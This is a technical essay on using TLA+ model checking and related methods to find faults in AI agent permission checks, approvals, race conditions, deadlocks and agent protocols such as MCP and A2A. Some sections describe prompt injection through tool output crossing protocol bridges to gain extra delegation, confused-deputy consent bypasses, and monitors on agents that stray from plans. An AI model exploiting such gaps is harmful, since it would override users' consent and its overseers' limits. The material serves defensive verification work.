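Tests can also preserve the wrong rule. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* describes an OpenClaw chat command, `/send`, that the documentation reserves for the owner. The code could authorise a non-owner to use it, and an existing test confirmed that non-owners could be authorised for commands, so the fault was visible only when the code was compared with the documentation.

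People reviewing a design can make a similar mistake. *Alloy caught what we missed!* describes a rule in Grace Commons, a library of software designs, that every grant or withdrawal of a permission needs its own signed record. The design did not stop one record from serving for both a grant and a withdrawal. The prose review had dismissed the problem because the project's record format happened to prevent it. Alloy, a specification language with an automatic analyser, produced a counterexample, and the project's developer added the missing requirement as an invariant. The developer was not an Alloy expert and had an AI draft the specification, so the benefit came mainly from having to state the requirement separately from the mechanism.

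Mindburn, which develops an open-source layer for approving or blocking agents' actions, has published a specification of an AND guard. The specification has six gates, and its invariant `AllowRequiresUnanimity` requires every gate to pass before the layer allows an action. Each gate can pass, deny, fail with an error or still be pending, so only one of the 4,096 combinations of gate results may lead to permission. On 29 April 2026, TLC found 32,775 distinct states and no violation.

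Two of Mindburn's other invariants forbid permission while a gate is in error or pending. Both follow from the unanimity rule, so they add explanation but no assurance. The specification's allow step also requires every gate to pass, so the rule and the step that should obey it are almost the same formula. Mindburn acknowledges that the result does not cover its production code, which is where a mistaken OR would be.

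### Missing conditions and other wrong guards

The command tool can have other wrong guards, and each has a case that exposes it. In the row on global settings, the policy requires a command to be on both a global list and the agent's list.

| Fault | Guard in the code | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | `request \in approved` | Approved, not listed |
| Global setting overrides a stricter local one | `request \in GlobalList /\ request \in approved` | Approved and on the global list, but not on the agent's list |
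| Wrong negation | `request \notin Allowlist /\ request \in approved` | Approved, not listed |
| Unsafe default | `(NoAllowlist \/ request \in Allowlist) /\ request \in approved` | Approved, and the owner has never set an allowlist |

Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, had a serious case of missing conditions. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes a feature, still experimental, that pauses a tool until a user or another system confirms the call. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the framework omitted three checks when it received a confirmation:

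- whether the tool was registered to the agent
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments matched the original call

Google scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, although it matters only if an attacker can already alter the session history. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists version 2.5.0 as the fix. The code tested none of the three conditions, so this was not an OR error. Only one of their eight possible combinations should have led to execution, but the code treated all eight the same.

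TLC can find such a flaw only if the specification records exactly what was approved. In the command tool, `approved` is a set of particular commands. If it were a single yes-or-no variable, the specification could not express a mismatch between the approved arguments and the executed ones.

OpenClaw's elevated-tool flaw looks more like an OR error. The code compared each entry on the list of permitted senders with several fields of the incoming message and accepted a match on any one of them. GitHub's *OpenClaw's elevated allowFrom accepted broader identity signals than specified within sender-scoped authorization* (2026) explains that the fields included the recipient's address and names that a sender can change. The patch, OpenClaw's *fix(security): tighten elevated allowFrom sender matching*, keeps the OR but by default compares only the sender's ID, phone number and "From" field. A display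 name now counts only if the owner marks the entry as a name.

The separate requirement to match both the global list and the agent's list was already in place, and the patch did not change it. The fault was an OR with too many alternatives, not a missing AND. GitHub rates the flaw moderate, and the advisory treats it as hardening because people mostly use OpenClaw in one-to-one chats or trusted groups. A specification that gives each sender one fixed identity would not reveal the flaw. To find it, the engineer would have to represent the display name separately and let the sender choose it.

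Products differ on whether a global setting may override a stricter local one. In OpenClaw, an agent's own settings can only restrict elevated mode further. Docker ranks the places where someone can set an agent's safety mode and uses the highest-ranked setting. The user's general configuration ranks above the individual agent's, so a user who chooses "autonomous" overrides an agent whose author chose "strict". Docker documents this behaviour, but the same code in OpenClaw would be a fault. OpenClaw has not always applied local restrictions. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could add bundled tools after filtering the core tools, so a tool stayed available even if the operator's policy denied it.

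Exemptions often introduce negation into a permission check. "Risky tools need approval" means that a tool may run if it is not risky or if someone has approved it, so the OR is correct here, and security depends on how the code decides what is risky. Snyk's *Incorrect Authorization Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.2.23-beta.1* (2026) describes a version of OpenClaw that exempted tools from approval based on names and metadata that an attacker could falsify. A specification that treats "risky" as a fixed property of each tool would miss this flaw too, so it has to include the label in the arbitrary output.

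An unsafe default appears only when nobody has configured the setting. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway by default did not deny logged-in callers access to high-risk session tools. TLC can find such a fault only if the initial states include one where the setting is unconfigured. Engineers can easily leave that state out because they tend to specify the system as they intend to configure it.

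### When a simpler method is enough

For a wrong connective in a single decision, an engineer doesn't need TLC. If the code has a function that takes the conditions as inputs, a few lines of Python can test the entire truth table:

```
for listed in (False, True):
    for approved in (False, True):
        assert may_run(listed, approved) == (listed and approved)
```

This has the advantage of running the real function.

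If the function takes a command and a session instead, property-based testing is a better fit. A program generates many inputs and checks each result against a stated property. Enough of the inputs must be able to expose the error. If 1% of the generated commands are on the allowlist and, independently, 1% have an approval, only about 2% of tests can expose the OR, and a run of 100 tests misses it about 14% of the time. The engineer can avoid this by drawing half the generated commands from the allowlist.

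An SMT solver suits rules with wildcards or numerical ranges, where there are too many inputs to list. The engineer asks for an input that the code permits and the policy forbids. For the command tool, the formula is

(listed ∨ approved) ∧ ¬(listed ∧ approved)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The solver might answer with listed true and approved false. If it shows that no answer exists, the guard permits nothing that the policy forbids. Amazon's Zelkova uses an SMT solver to check access policies in this way, for instance to determine whether a storage bucket is open to the public.

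An engineer who already has a TLA+ specification of sessions and approvals can check the guard there by adding one invariant. A model checker becomes more useful when running one command changes which others may run. Suppose the allowlist also contains "configure", a command that edits the allowlist. A user approves "configure", which adds "delete" to the list, and then approves "delete". The guard correctly used AND both times, yet after six steps the agent has run a command that the owner never listed. An invariant about the current allowlist would hold throughout, so to catch this the engineer has to write one about the owner's original list.

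### Permission escalation in Amazon's cloud

Security engineers faced this problem in cloud computing before they faced it in agents. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) looks for it in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system of Amazon Web Services. IAM policies allow or deny actions by users and roles, which are identities a user or program can take on temporarily.

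IAM itself uses both OR and AND. Within one account, a request succeeds if either the caller's policy or the resource's policy allows it. If the caller and the resource belong to different accounts, both must allow it. Leaving out denials and other limits, the rule is

((S ∧ R) ∨ I) ∧ (R ∨ S)

where S means "same account", R means that the resource's policy allows the request, and I means that the caller's policy does. If S is true, the formula reduces to R ∨ I, and if S is false, to R ∧ I. A tester who tries only requests within one account would never see the AND.

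In Shevrin and Margalit's main example, an administrator role in one department may manage that department's roles but not its own permissions. A storage bucket admits only roles from another department. Both rules work as written, but IAM still lets someone with the administrator's credentials create a new role, give it wider powers, assume it, delete the bucket's policy and read the files.

Shevrin and Margalit describe the whole organisation with true-or-false variables. Some represent its roles, policies and resources, and others represent which credentials the attacker holds. Each policy document is either original, updated or deleted. If the attacker can update a policy, they assume the new version permits whatever the attacker wants, so they don't need to represent its text. They also assume that conditions outside IAM, such as the caller's network address, favour the attacker. This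 can produce false alarms, but it avoids missing an attack just because the network might have blocked it.

For each number of steps k, the search builds a formula for "the attacker reaches the target in k steps" and uses a solver called Z3 to check whether any values satisfy it. On a laptop, with a single account of 200 to 700 resources, it found planted attacks of one to five steps in under 40 seconds. A version that kept names as text instead of encoding them as true-or-false variables often reached the 20-minute limit. Searching for a two-step attack took 63 seconds with 10 accounts, 84 seconds with 20 and about six and a half minutes with 80, all longer than the abstract's figure of under a minute for tens of accounts.

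They also gave the tool to a cloud security team at a large financial institution, which tried it on about 100 accounts not yet in production. The team asked 141 questions of the form "who can reach this resource?", and 99 returned at least one route. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and only two had five. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the routes needed fixing, since some of the single-step routes were access that people were supposed to have. A tool such as Zelkova, which examines only the current permissions, could in principle have found the single-step routes, but finding the other 40% required searching through changes of state.

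A fault as simple as writing OR instead of AND came from a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing all the account numbers. Its denial therefore applied to a role in the original account and had no effect on the role of the same name in the new one.

The search found no attack within ten steps for the remaining 42 questions. That does not prove those resources safe, because Shevrin and Margalit had removed the part of the algorithm that can rule out longer attacks. The study also covers only one institution, and Shevrin worked at Citi, whose security engineers supplied the data and took part in the evaluation. Still, changing one policy document was usually enough to block most of the routes to a given target.

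## Faults that need several steps or several components

A guard that combines its conditions correctly can still fail if something changes between the test and the action. Suppose a gateway lets strangers ask to be paired with an agent, but allows only one pending request at a time so that nobody can flood the owner. OpenClaw's published specifications include a cap of this kind. The code reads a counter of pending requests. If it is 0, the code stores the new request and sets the counter to 1. Otherwise, the code refuses the request.

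Two requests, A and B, arrive together. Each takes two steps, a read and then either a write or a refusal, so the four steps can happen in six orders.

| Order of steps | A sees | B sees | Requests stored | Cap respected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B is refused | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A is refused | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 0 | 0 | 2 | **No** |
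| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 0 | 0 | 2 | **No** |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 0 | 0 | 2 | **No** |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 0 | 0 | 2 | **No** |

This is a race, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of steps. The cap holds only if the first request to read also writes before any other request reads. With n simultaneous requests, that write can fall in any of the 2n − 1 remaining places in the order, and only the first is safe. The share of safe orders therefore shrinks as requests are added, and with ten requests it is one in 19. In practice the orders are not equally likely. A request's read and write may be a millisecond apart, so the safe orders happen almost every time and the code passes its tests.

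TLC checks every order of steps equally. In the specification below, `seen` records what each request read. `[r \in Requests |-> None]` is a table whose entries are all None, `EXCEPT` changes one entry of a table, and `Cardinality` counts the members of a set.

```
EXTENDS Naturals, FiniteSets
CONSTANTS Requests, None
VARIABLES count, seen, pending
vars == <<count, seen, pending>>

Init     == /\ count = 0
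            /\ seen = [r \in Requests |-> None]
            /\ pending = {}

Read(r)  == /\ seen[r] = None
            /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![r] = count]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<count, pending>>

Write(r) == /\ seen[r] = 0
            /\ r \notin pending
            /\ count' = seen[r] + 1
            /\ pending' = pending \cup {r}
            /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next == \E r \in Requests : Read(r) \/ Write(r)
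Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

AtMostOnePending == Cardinality(pending) <= 1
```

With two requests there are 11 reachable states, and the invariant fails in one of them, after two reads and two writes. (TLC also reports a deadlock by default when it reaches a state with no next step. This specification simply stops when both requests are finished, so the engineer has to switch that check off.)

The invariant counts the stored requests and does not use the counter's value. Each write sets the counter to 1, so the counter is at most 1 in all 11 states. If an engineer wrote the cap as `count <= 1`, the model checker would pass the design even though it can store two requests.

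The repair is to make the test and the write a single step:

```
Admit(r) == /\ count = 0
            /\ count' = 1
            /\ pending' = pending \cup {r}
```

The variable `seen` is no longer needed, and TLC finds three states: nothing pending, A pending and B pending. Code can do the same with a lock, a database transaction, or a conditional write that sets the counter to 1 only if it is still 0. But as with the repaired `Close`, the real code may not do this in one step. If the gateway runs as two processes, a lock inside one does not block the other, but a specification that contains only `Admit` would still pass.

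### Reused approvals and repeated messages

An approval is another fact that code reads before it acts. The invoice specification recorded payments in a set called `paid`, and adding an invoice that was already in the set changed nothing. The agent could therefore pay invoice 118 twice on one approval without violating `PaidMeansApproved`. The specification would have to count payments to express the rule that an invoice is paid at most once.

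`Approvals` is a set of approval numbers, each tied to one tool call with its exact arguments. `granted` holds the approvals that the code accepts, and `uses` counts the payments made under each approval. `@` stands for the old value of the entry.

```
Pay(a) == /\ a \in granted
          /\ uses' = [uses EXCEPT ![a] = @ + 1]
          /\ UNCHANGED granted

UsedAtMostOnce == \A a \in Approvals : uses[a] <= 1
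```

TLC finds a three-step violation in which the user grants one approval and the agent pays twice. Replacing the last line of `Pay` with `granted' = granted \ {a}` removes the approval when it is used, which fixes the fault as long as the code never reuses an approval number. If the code checks the approval in one step and removes it in another, two workers can both check it before either removes it, and both can then pay. Two pairing requests could both get past the cap in the same way.

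The product itself doesn't need the `uses` counter. The specification includes it so that the invariant can refer to what happened, rather than to the code's own record of it.

Repeated messages need similar treatment. A messaging service usually resends a message if it gets no acknowledgement in time, so the gateway may receive "pay invoice 118" twice from a user who sent it once. An attacker may also capture a message and send it again, as the attacker in Zheng and Zhang's specifications can. This is called replay. An engineer can represent both resending and replay by keeping messages in a set and never removing them, so that any message can arrive again at any time. The code must record the identifiers of the messages it has handled, and the invariant is that no identifier has produced more than one payment.

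An effect outside the system is harder to handle because the gateway cannot update its own database and the bank's in one step. It has to update one first, and it may crash before it updates the other.

| Order | State after a crash between the steps | After a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Record the message as handled, then pay | Recorded, not paid | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Pay, then record the message as handled | Paid, not recorded | The gateway pays twice |

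The first order satisfies "at most once", which is a safety property. The second satisfies "at least once", a liveness property, if the gateway keeps retrying. Getting both requires the bank's help. The gateway sends an identifier with the payment, and the bank ignores any payment whose identifier it has already processed.

If an agent's payment tool times out, the language model may call it again, and the surrounding code may give the new call a new identifier. The bank then treats the two calls as separate payments. To prevent this, the code has to derive the identifier from something that stays the same across attempts, such as the approval.

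### A language model between the read and the write

A time-of-check to time-of-use fault occurs when a condition changes between a check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies these faults in agents, where the change happens between tool calls. For example, an agent might check a file with one call and send it with another, and an attacker could replace the file in between. The paper proposes rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring the state that the agent relies on, and fusing two tools into one, which is the closest of the three to an atomic step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the three together reduced the rate of these faults from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. It also describes follow-up work that found the same kind of fault in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can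 change between the agent's plan and its click.

Language models make such races much more likely because they are slow. Suppose other users change a record at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. If ordinary code reads the record and acts on it five milliseconds later, the chance that a change falls in the gap is about 1 in 120,000. If a language model spends 30 seconds composing a reply between the read and the write, the chance is about 5%. A TLA+ specification usually has no clock, so TLC reports the same counterexample in both cases, even though users would run into the race far more often in the second.

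The delay also makes locking, the usual repair, more awkward. A database can lock a record for a few milliseconds without anyone noticing, but a 30-second lock holds up everyone else who needs it. Instead, the agent can work without a lock, and the code can check before writing whether anything the agent read has changed. If it has, the code discards the language model's work and starts again.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies these faults in TLA+. In its example, a flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th, though no component has malfunctioned.

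Khan's specification treats each operation as a read, a period of generation and a write. He calls the travel fault stale generation and defines it as follows. One agent's operation i reads a piece of shared memory at time rᵢ and writes its result at time wᵢ. Another agent's operation j writes to the same piece of memory at time wⱼ. The fault occurs if

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. TLC found an example with two agents and one piece of memory: the first agent reads an empty cell at time 0, the second fills it at time 1, and the first commits its work at time 2. The first agent's read was accurate when it happened. Khan had TLC check whether accurate reads are enough to rule out stale generation, and the same example shows that they are not.

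He defined three more faults, each with a small example.

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes the data while the language model is still working from the old version |
| Phantom tool | The agent plans to use a tool, and someone removes it before the call |
| Causal cascade | The system undoes one agent's work, but keeps work that another agent based on it |
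| Tool-effect reordering | Tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended |

The phantom tool resembles a revoked permission. If an administrator removes a tool while the language model is writing a call to it, a guard that checked the tool list at the start of the turn will still allow the call.

Khan says database researchers have known about closely related faults for decades. He claims that the programs and proofs he built around these faults are new. He wrote detectors in Rust and used Verus, a proof tool for Rust programs, to show that they match his formal definitions, except that the causal cascade detector matches a broader condition and can raise false alarms. He then ran agents using GPT-4o in three small workflows, with 100 sessions for each combination of workflow and safeguard. In the first, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document; in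 the second, an executor followed a planner's plan; and in the third, a reporter, a triager and an engineer handled a support ticket.

| Safeguard | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checking for changes before a write | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The figures are the share of sessions with stale generation. They are weak evidence of how common stale generation is, because Khan designed the first workflow to cause it every time and the second to avoid it.

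In the remaining 3% of sessions, the triager read the ticket, decided what to do and passed the decision on without writing anything to shared memory. The safeguard checks for changes only when an agent writes, so it never examined the triager's stale read. Database engineers know this gap too, and a stricter version of the safeguard closes it by also checking read-only operations.

Prevention was cheaper than Khan expected. Locking raised the cost of the support-ticket workflow by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on the cost of the other two workflows. Checking before writes made no detectable difference to average session cost, but a more sensitive comparison found an increase of about 8% in one workflow. Khan presents these as costs of the stricter safeguard, but they seem to come from the version that left the 3%. In a separate experiment with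 heavy competition for the same data, the safeguard added about one repeated generation for each piece of work it threw away.

A stale read does not always change an agent's decision. Khan reran some of the affected steps with current data to see whether the agent would have decided differently. The reviewer agent decided differently in all 43 cases, the engineer in 18 of 33, and the editor, which hardly used what it had read, in none of 100.

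It is unclear how often these faults occur in deployed systems. Khan ran his detector on 600 recorded runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures and found no stale generation. Those runs were the 48% of the records that his software could parse, and few of them had agents that read and then wrote shared data. Stale generation between agents also requires a framework that keeps an old copy of the data throughout a long generation, and he found no deployed framework that does this.

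Simpler faults with shared data were easy to find. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list was lost at the end of a run because a later component overwrote it with an empty value. Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory, lets several agents share a block of text. When Khan had four agents add to one block at the same time, 18 of 24 additions were lost.

He also found that ToolNode, a component of the LangGraph framework, starts all the tool calls in a turn at once. He gave agents five tools for setting up a database, the last of which turned on live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several calls together in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the calls took effect out of order, sometimes sending traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The delays were simulated, so the rate means little. The fault is easy to overlook because the transcript lists the results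 in the order the agent requested them. Running the calls one at a time removed the fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 never triggered it, because it requested one tool at a time.

Khan assumes that no agent is malicious, which makes his figures optimistic for security. An attacker who can edit a shared record can make the change while the language model is working, rather than waiting for it to happen by chance.

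### Agents that wait for each other

Locks prevent some races but can create deadlocks, where each of several agents waits for another and none can continue. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A developer agent locks the code repository and then needs the build server. An agent that runs automated tests locks the build server and then needs the repository. Either agent can finish if it runs alone, but if each takes its first lock before the other finishes, both wait forever.

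TraceFix uses TLC to remove such faults from coordination plans that a language model has written. It works in five stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which they may send messages.
2. It writes each agent's part in PlusCal, a language that looks like ordinary pseudocode and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent will have to make a decision, the PlusCal code offers both options, so TLC tries both.
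3. TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that the agents cannot deadlock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end.
4. If TLC finds a counterexample, the language model receives it and revises the plan. This repeats until TLC accepts the plan.
5. The accepted PlusCal code goes into the agents' prompts. While they work, a monitor rejects any use of a lock, channel or message type that the plan does not declare.

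Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. TLC accepted the language model's first plan for 30 of them, and the other 18 needed between one and four repairs. The first plan passed for 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. Messages caused most of the failures. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, including one based on the dining philosophers, a textbook deadlock problem.

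Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. One recurring fault involved repeated messages. In a task about writing a survey paper, a data analyst agent answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. If the reviewer sent a researcher's section back for revision, the researcher asked the analyst for data again but got no answer. The researcher, the reviewer and the editor then waited. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. The repair made the analyst keep answering until every researcher had said they were finished. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

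Xia and colleagues tested whether this helped in practice by running all the tasks in simulation under four arrangements. The table gives the results with GPT-5 mini, from 432 runs of each arrangement. Livelock means the agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompts, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
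| Plan in the prompts, no check against the declared locks and channels | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents share a chat room, with no locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but often left work unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two arrangements.

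The table does not isolate the benefit of model checking, because the agents in the second row also had the accepted plan in their prompts. To isolate it, Xia and colleagues compared plans that TLC had accepted with plans it had rejected on 15 tasks, using the monitor for both. With the accepted plans, deadlocks and livelocks fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when the simulation made tools fail. In the task with the repository and the build server, both plans met every objective when nothing went wrong, but with two injected failures the rejected plan met only 70.8% of them.

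Even with an accepted plan, about one run in seven got stuck. TLC checks the plan, but the agents do not always follow it. A language model can depart from the order of steps in its prompt, and the monitor checks which channels and locks an agent uses but not that order. On five occasions TLC ran out of time, and the repair simplified the plan by shortening the message queues it allowed or leaving out some of the retries, so the accepted plan no longer covered everything the task called for.

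TraceFix does not model an attacker, and its requirements concern coordination rather than security. Its results are still relevant to permission checks and approvals because they show how often a plausible plan for several components fails once retries are possible. But they come from one team's own benchmark, with a single language model as the designer.

### Checking published protocols

Agents from different companies coordinate through published protocols, which are written mostly in prose. Zheng and Zhang, whose rule about closing sessions appears above, examined five of these protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. The other three were the Agent Negotiation Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors.

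The method begins by extracting every clause that affects behaviour or security from a protocol's documents. For MCP, this produced 37 clauses from eight documents. A table lists each clause with its source, who it applies to, and how binding it is. Three of the labels for bindingness come from internet standards, where MUST means compulsory, SHOULD means recommended, and MAY means optional. A fourth covers matters the protocol leaves unspecified.

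The clauses then become steps of three kinds in a TLA+ specification. Protocol actions are what the documents allow, such as opening a session. Environment actions are events that nobody intends as an attack, such as a token expiring. Adversary actions are what an attacker can do, including injecting instructions into a tool's output and forging a list of capabilities. The labels in a counterexample show whether the violation requires an attacker or can happen in normal use.

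Zheng and Zhang check each specification against eleven principles.

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | No action succeeds for an agent that has not proved who it is |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of tools or capabilities to the agent that published it |
| Delegation | An agent cannot hand on more authority than it has |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the system prompt or control instructions |
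| Consent | The user explicitly agrees before a sensitive operation |
| Audit | Every operation leaves a record |
| Safe failure | After an error, the system takes the most restrictive option |
| Credentials | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure and a valid type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover suspension, resumption and recovery from errors |
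| Composition | Security survives when protocols are joined together |

How these properties are written as invariants affects what TLC can find. The audit invariant, for example, requires at least as many audit records as messages. A duplicate record of one message can offset a missing record of another, so a system could satisfy the invariant and still fail to log an attack.

Zheng and Zhang run TLC separately for each principle, so that one violation does not hide another. They report 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. They then replay counterexamples on real software. An adapter translates each step into a call to the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to build on the protocol, and a test checks whether the real system breaks the same rule. They report 42 such tests, on the reference SDKs of two protocols and on official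 servers. They found, for example, that MCP's rules require servers to sanitise tool output, but the reference SDK does not do so.

Replaying a TLC counterexample against code that people run can show that the fault exists there, which TLC alone cannot do. A failure to reproduce the counterexample is inconclusive, because the code may be safer than the protocol requires or the adapter may have translated a step wrongly.

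### Delegation and consent across a bridge

Suppose an invoice agent may read invoices and pay them. It asks a summarising agent for help and delegates only the right to read. The summarising agent then asks a translation agent for help, and must not be able to give it the right to pay. Zheng and Zhang write this requirement as

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

for any two different agents A and B: what A delegates to B must be among A's original capabilities. This formula is stricter than it looks. If the summarising agent had no capabilities of its own, it cannot pass on even the right to read, although the invoice agent had that right and gave it away knowingly. The formula is also too lenient in one case. If the summarising agent happens to have a right to pay from some other job, it may give that right to the translation agent.

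A designer who wants to allow re-delegation can check that each grant gives no more than the one before it. Let D₀ be the first agent's capabilities and Dₖ the set that the k-th delegation passes on. If Dₖ ⊆ Dₖ₋₁ at every step, then Dₙ ⊆ D₀ however long the chain is. For this check, the specification has to record which grant each delegation came from. The code needs the same record to cancel all the later grants when the first is withdrawn.

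When software connects two protocols, an action can go through without the consent that one of them requires. For example, one protocol might require the user to confirm every payment while another has no confirmation step, with a bridge translating messages between them. An agent that requests a payment through the first protocol triggers a confirmation prompt. But if the agent sends the request through the second protocol, the bridge uses its own credentials to forward it to the payment tool without asking the user. Security engineers call the bridge a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

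To catch this fault, a specification has to include both protocols and the bridge, and its invariant has to require that the tool runs no sensitive operation without consent, whichever route the request took. The fix in the code is similar: send the record of consent with the request, and have the last component before the tool check it.

Zheng and Zhang built five joined specifications of this kind. In one, an injected instruction in an MCP tool's output crosses a bridge and leads an A2A agent to delegate more authority than it was given. In another, one tool server passes requests to a second server that the user doesn't know about, so text injected at the second server reaches the user's agent as if it came from the first. TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants. The exception was an isolation rule in the specification of federated delegation, where agents delegate across organisations.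 All five invariants for the chained tool servers failed, and Zheng and Zhang describe this arrangement as the most widely deployed.

### How much weight the AgentRFC results can bear

Zheng and Zhang chose many of the requirements themselves. They acknowledge this and sort the violations into four classes, depending on whether the protocol requires the property, recommends it, does not mention it, or omits a whole layer that they consider necessary. Only two of the nine examples in their table, both for MCP, involve a property that the protocol states with the word MUST. The other seven may be sensible requirements, but failing to meet them does not break the protocol's own rules.

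Some of the violations also follow directly from what a protocol omits. A2A's documents do not limit delegation, so nothing in the specification of A2A prevents an agent from delegating too much, and TLC finds an agent doing so. Anyone checking the documents for a limit would have learned the same thing. TLC is more useful when a protocol has a rule and a particular sequence of steps bypasses it.

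The joined specifications have a similar weakness. According to Zheng and Zhang, none of the 20 violations would be visible in a single protocol. That is true of the complete attack, but consent can be lost across a bridge only if one side does not enforce it, and checking their consent principle should already have exposed that failure. The composition rule that a flaw in one protocol must not correlate with changes in the other is also hard to interpret. A correlation is a fact about many behaviours, so the invariant that TLC checked must be some narrower condition, which they do not print.

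The preprint leaves out much of the evidence. It gives the total of 33 violations but not the matrix they come from. It also reports that TLC checked one of the five protocols against only seven principles, which is hard to reconcile with a full matrix of 55. According to the introduction, the 42 tests confirmed violations in real software, but the discussion describes implementation testing as ongoing. Zheng and Zhang say they are still disclosing some findings to the affected developers and will publish the details later. This is normal practice in security research, but nobody else can check the results until then.

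Zheng and Zhang address the possibility of errors in the specifications by labeling them separately. They label a counterexample MODEL-FAIL if it depends on an assumption that the documents do not support, and AMBIGUITY-FAIL if the documents can be read in more than one way. ANP, which exists only as a white paper, has the highest share of ambiguous findings. These labels help prevent a mistake in the specification from being reported as a flaw in the protocol, and other work of this kind would benefit from them. But Zheng and Zhang do not say how many findings received each label, so readers cannot tell how many of the 33 violations are faults that a protocol's designers would need to fix.

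## What a passing check shows and what can make it empty

A counterexample can come from a mistake in the specification, and so can a pass. When TLC reports no violation, it has established that every reachable state of this specification satisfies this invariant, with these bounds and under these assumptions. For the invoice agent, the four parts look like this:

| Part | In the invoice check | What the pass leaves open |
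|---|---|---|
| Invariant | `PaidMeansApproved` | The agent may pay one invoice twice |
| Specification | The steps Output, Approve and Pay | The real code may have other steps |
| Bounds | Three invoices | A fault may need four |
| Assumptions | The parser produces a member of `Calls` or nothing | The parser may read one request as two |

An invariant copied from the code can hide a fault, as in the command tool example. A specification can also easily omit a channel, such as the chat window that loads images. Even a specification that was accurate when an engineer wrote it can become wrong when the code changes.

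TLC adds a small uncertainty. To save memory, it stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the whole state, so it would skip a new state whose fingerprint matched that of an earlier one. In a search of 7.7 million states, like the one in TraceFix, the chance that any two states share a fingerprint is about 1 in 600,000.

### A fault that needs three agents

Suppose agents can delegate access to invoices. An agent at level 0 has no access, an agent at level 1 may read invoices, and an agent at level 2 may also pay them. In the specification below, `giver` records where each agent got its level, and `1..n` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to n.

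```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANTS Agents, Owner, None
ASSUME Owner \in Agents /\ None \notin Agents
VARIABLES level, giver
vars == <<level, giver>>

Init == /\ level = [a \in Agents |-> IF a = Owner THEN 2 ELSE 0]
        /\ giver = [a \in Agents |-> None]

Limit(a) == IF giver[a] = None THEN level[a]
                               ELSE level[giver[a]]

Delegate(a, b) ==
    /\ level[a] > 0
    /\ level[b] = 0
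    /\ \E n \in 1..Limit(a) : level' = [level EXCEPT ![b] = n]
    /\ giver' = [giver EXCEPT ![b] = a]

Next == \E a, b \in Agents : Delegate(a, b)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NeverGrows == \A a \in Agents :
    giver[a] # None => level[a] <= level[giver[a]]
```

The fault is in the last line of `Limit`. When agent A gives authority to agent B and B passes it on, the code compares the new grant with A's level instead of B's. A programmer could make this mistake if the code keeps permissions in the parent session's record.

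With two agents and the deadlock check switched off, TLC finds three states, and the invariant holds in all of them. Only the owner's agent ever delegates, and it has no giver, so the faulty line never runs. With three agents there are 17 reachable states, and two of them violate the invariant. TLC reports a behaviour like this one:

1. the invoice agent, which belongs to the owner, is at level 2, and the other two are at level 0
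2. the summarising agent is at level 1, which it got from the invoice agent
3. the translation agent is at level 2, which it got from the summarising agent

The translation agent can now pay invoices, although the agent that gave it access could only read them. Zheng and Zhang ran checks with two or three agents, and could have caught a fault like this only in the checks with three.

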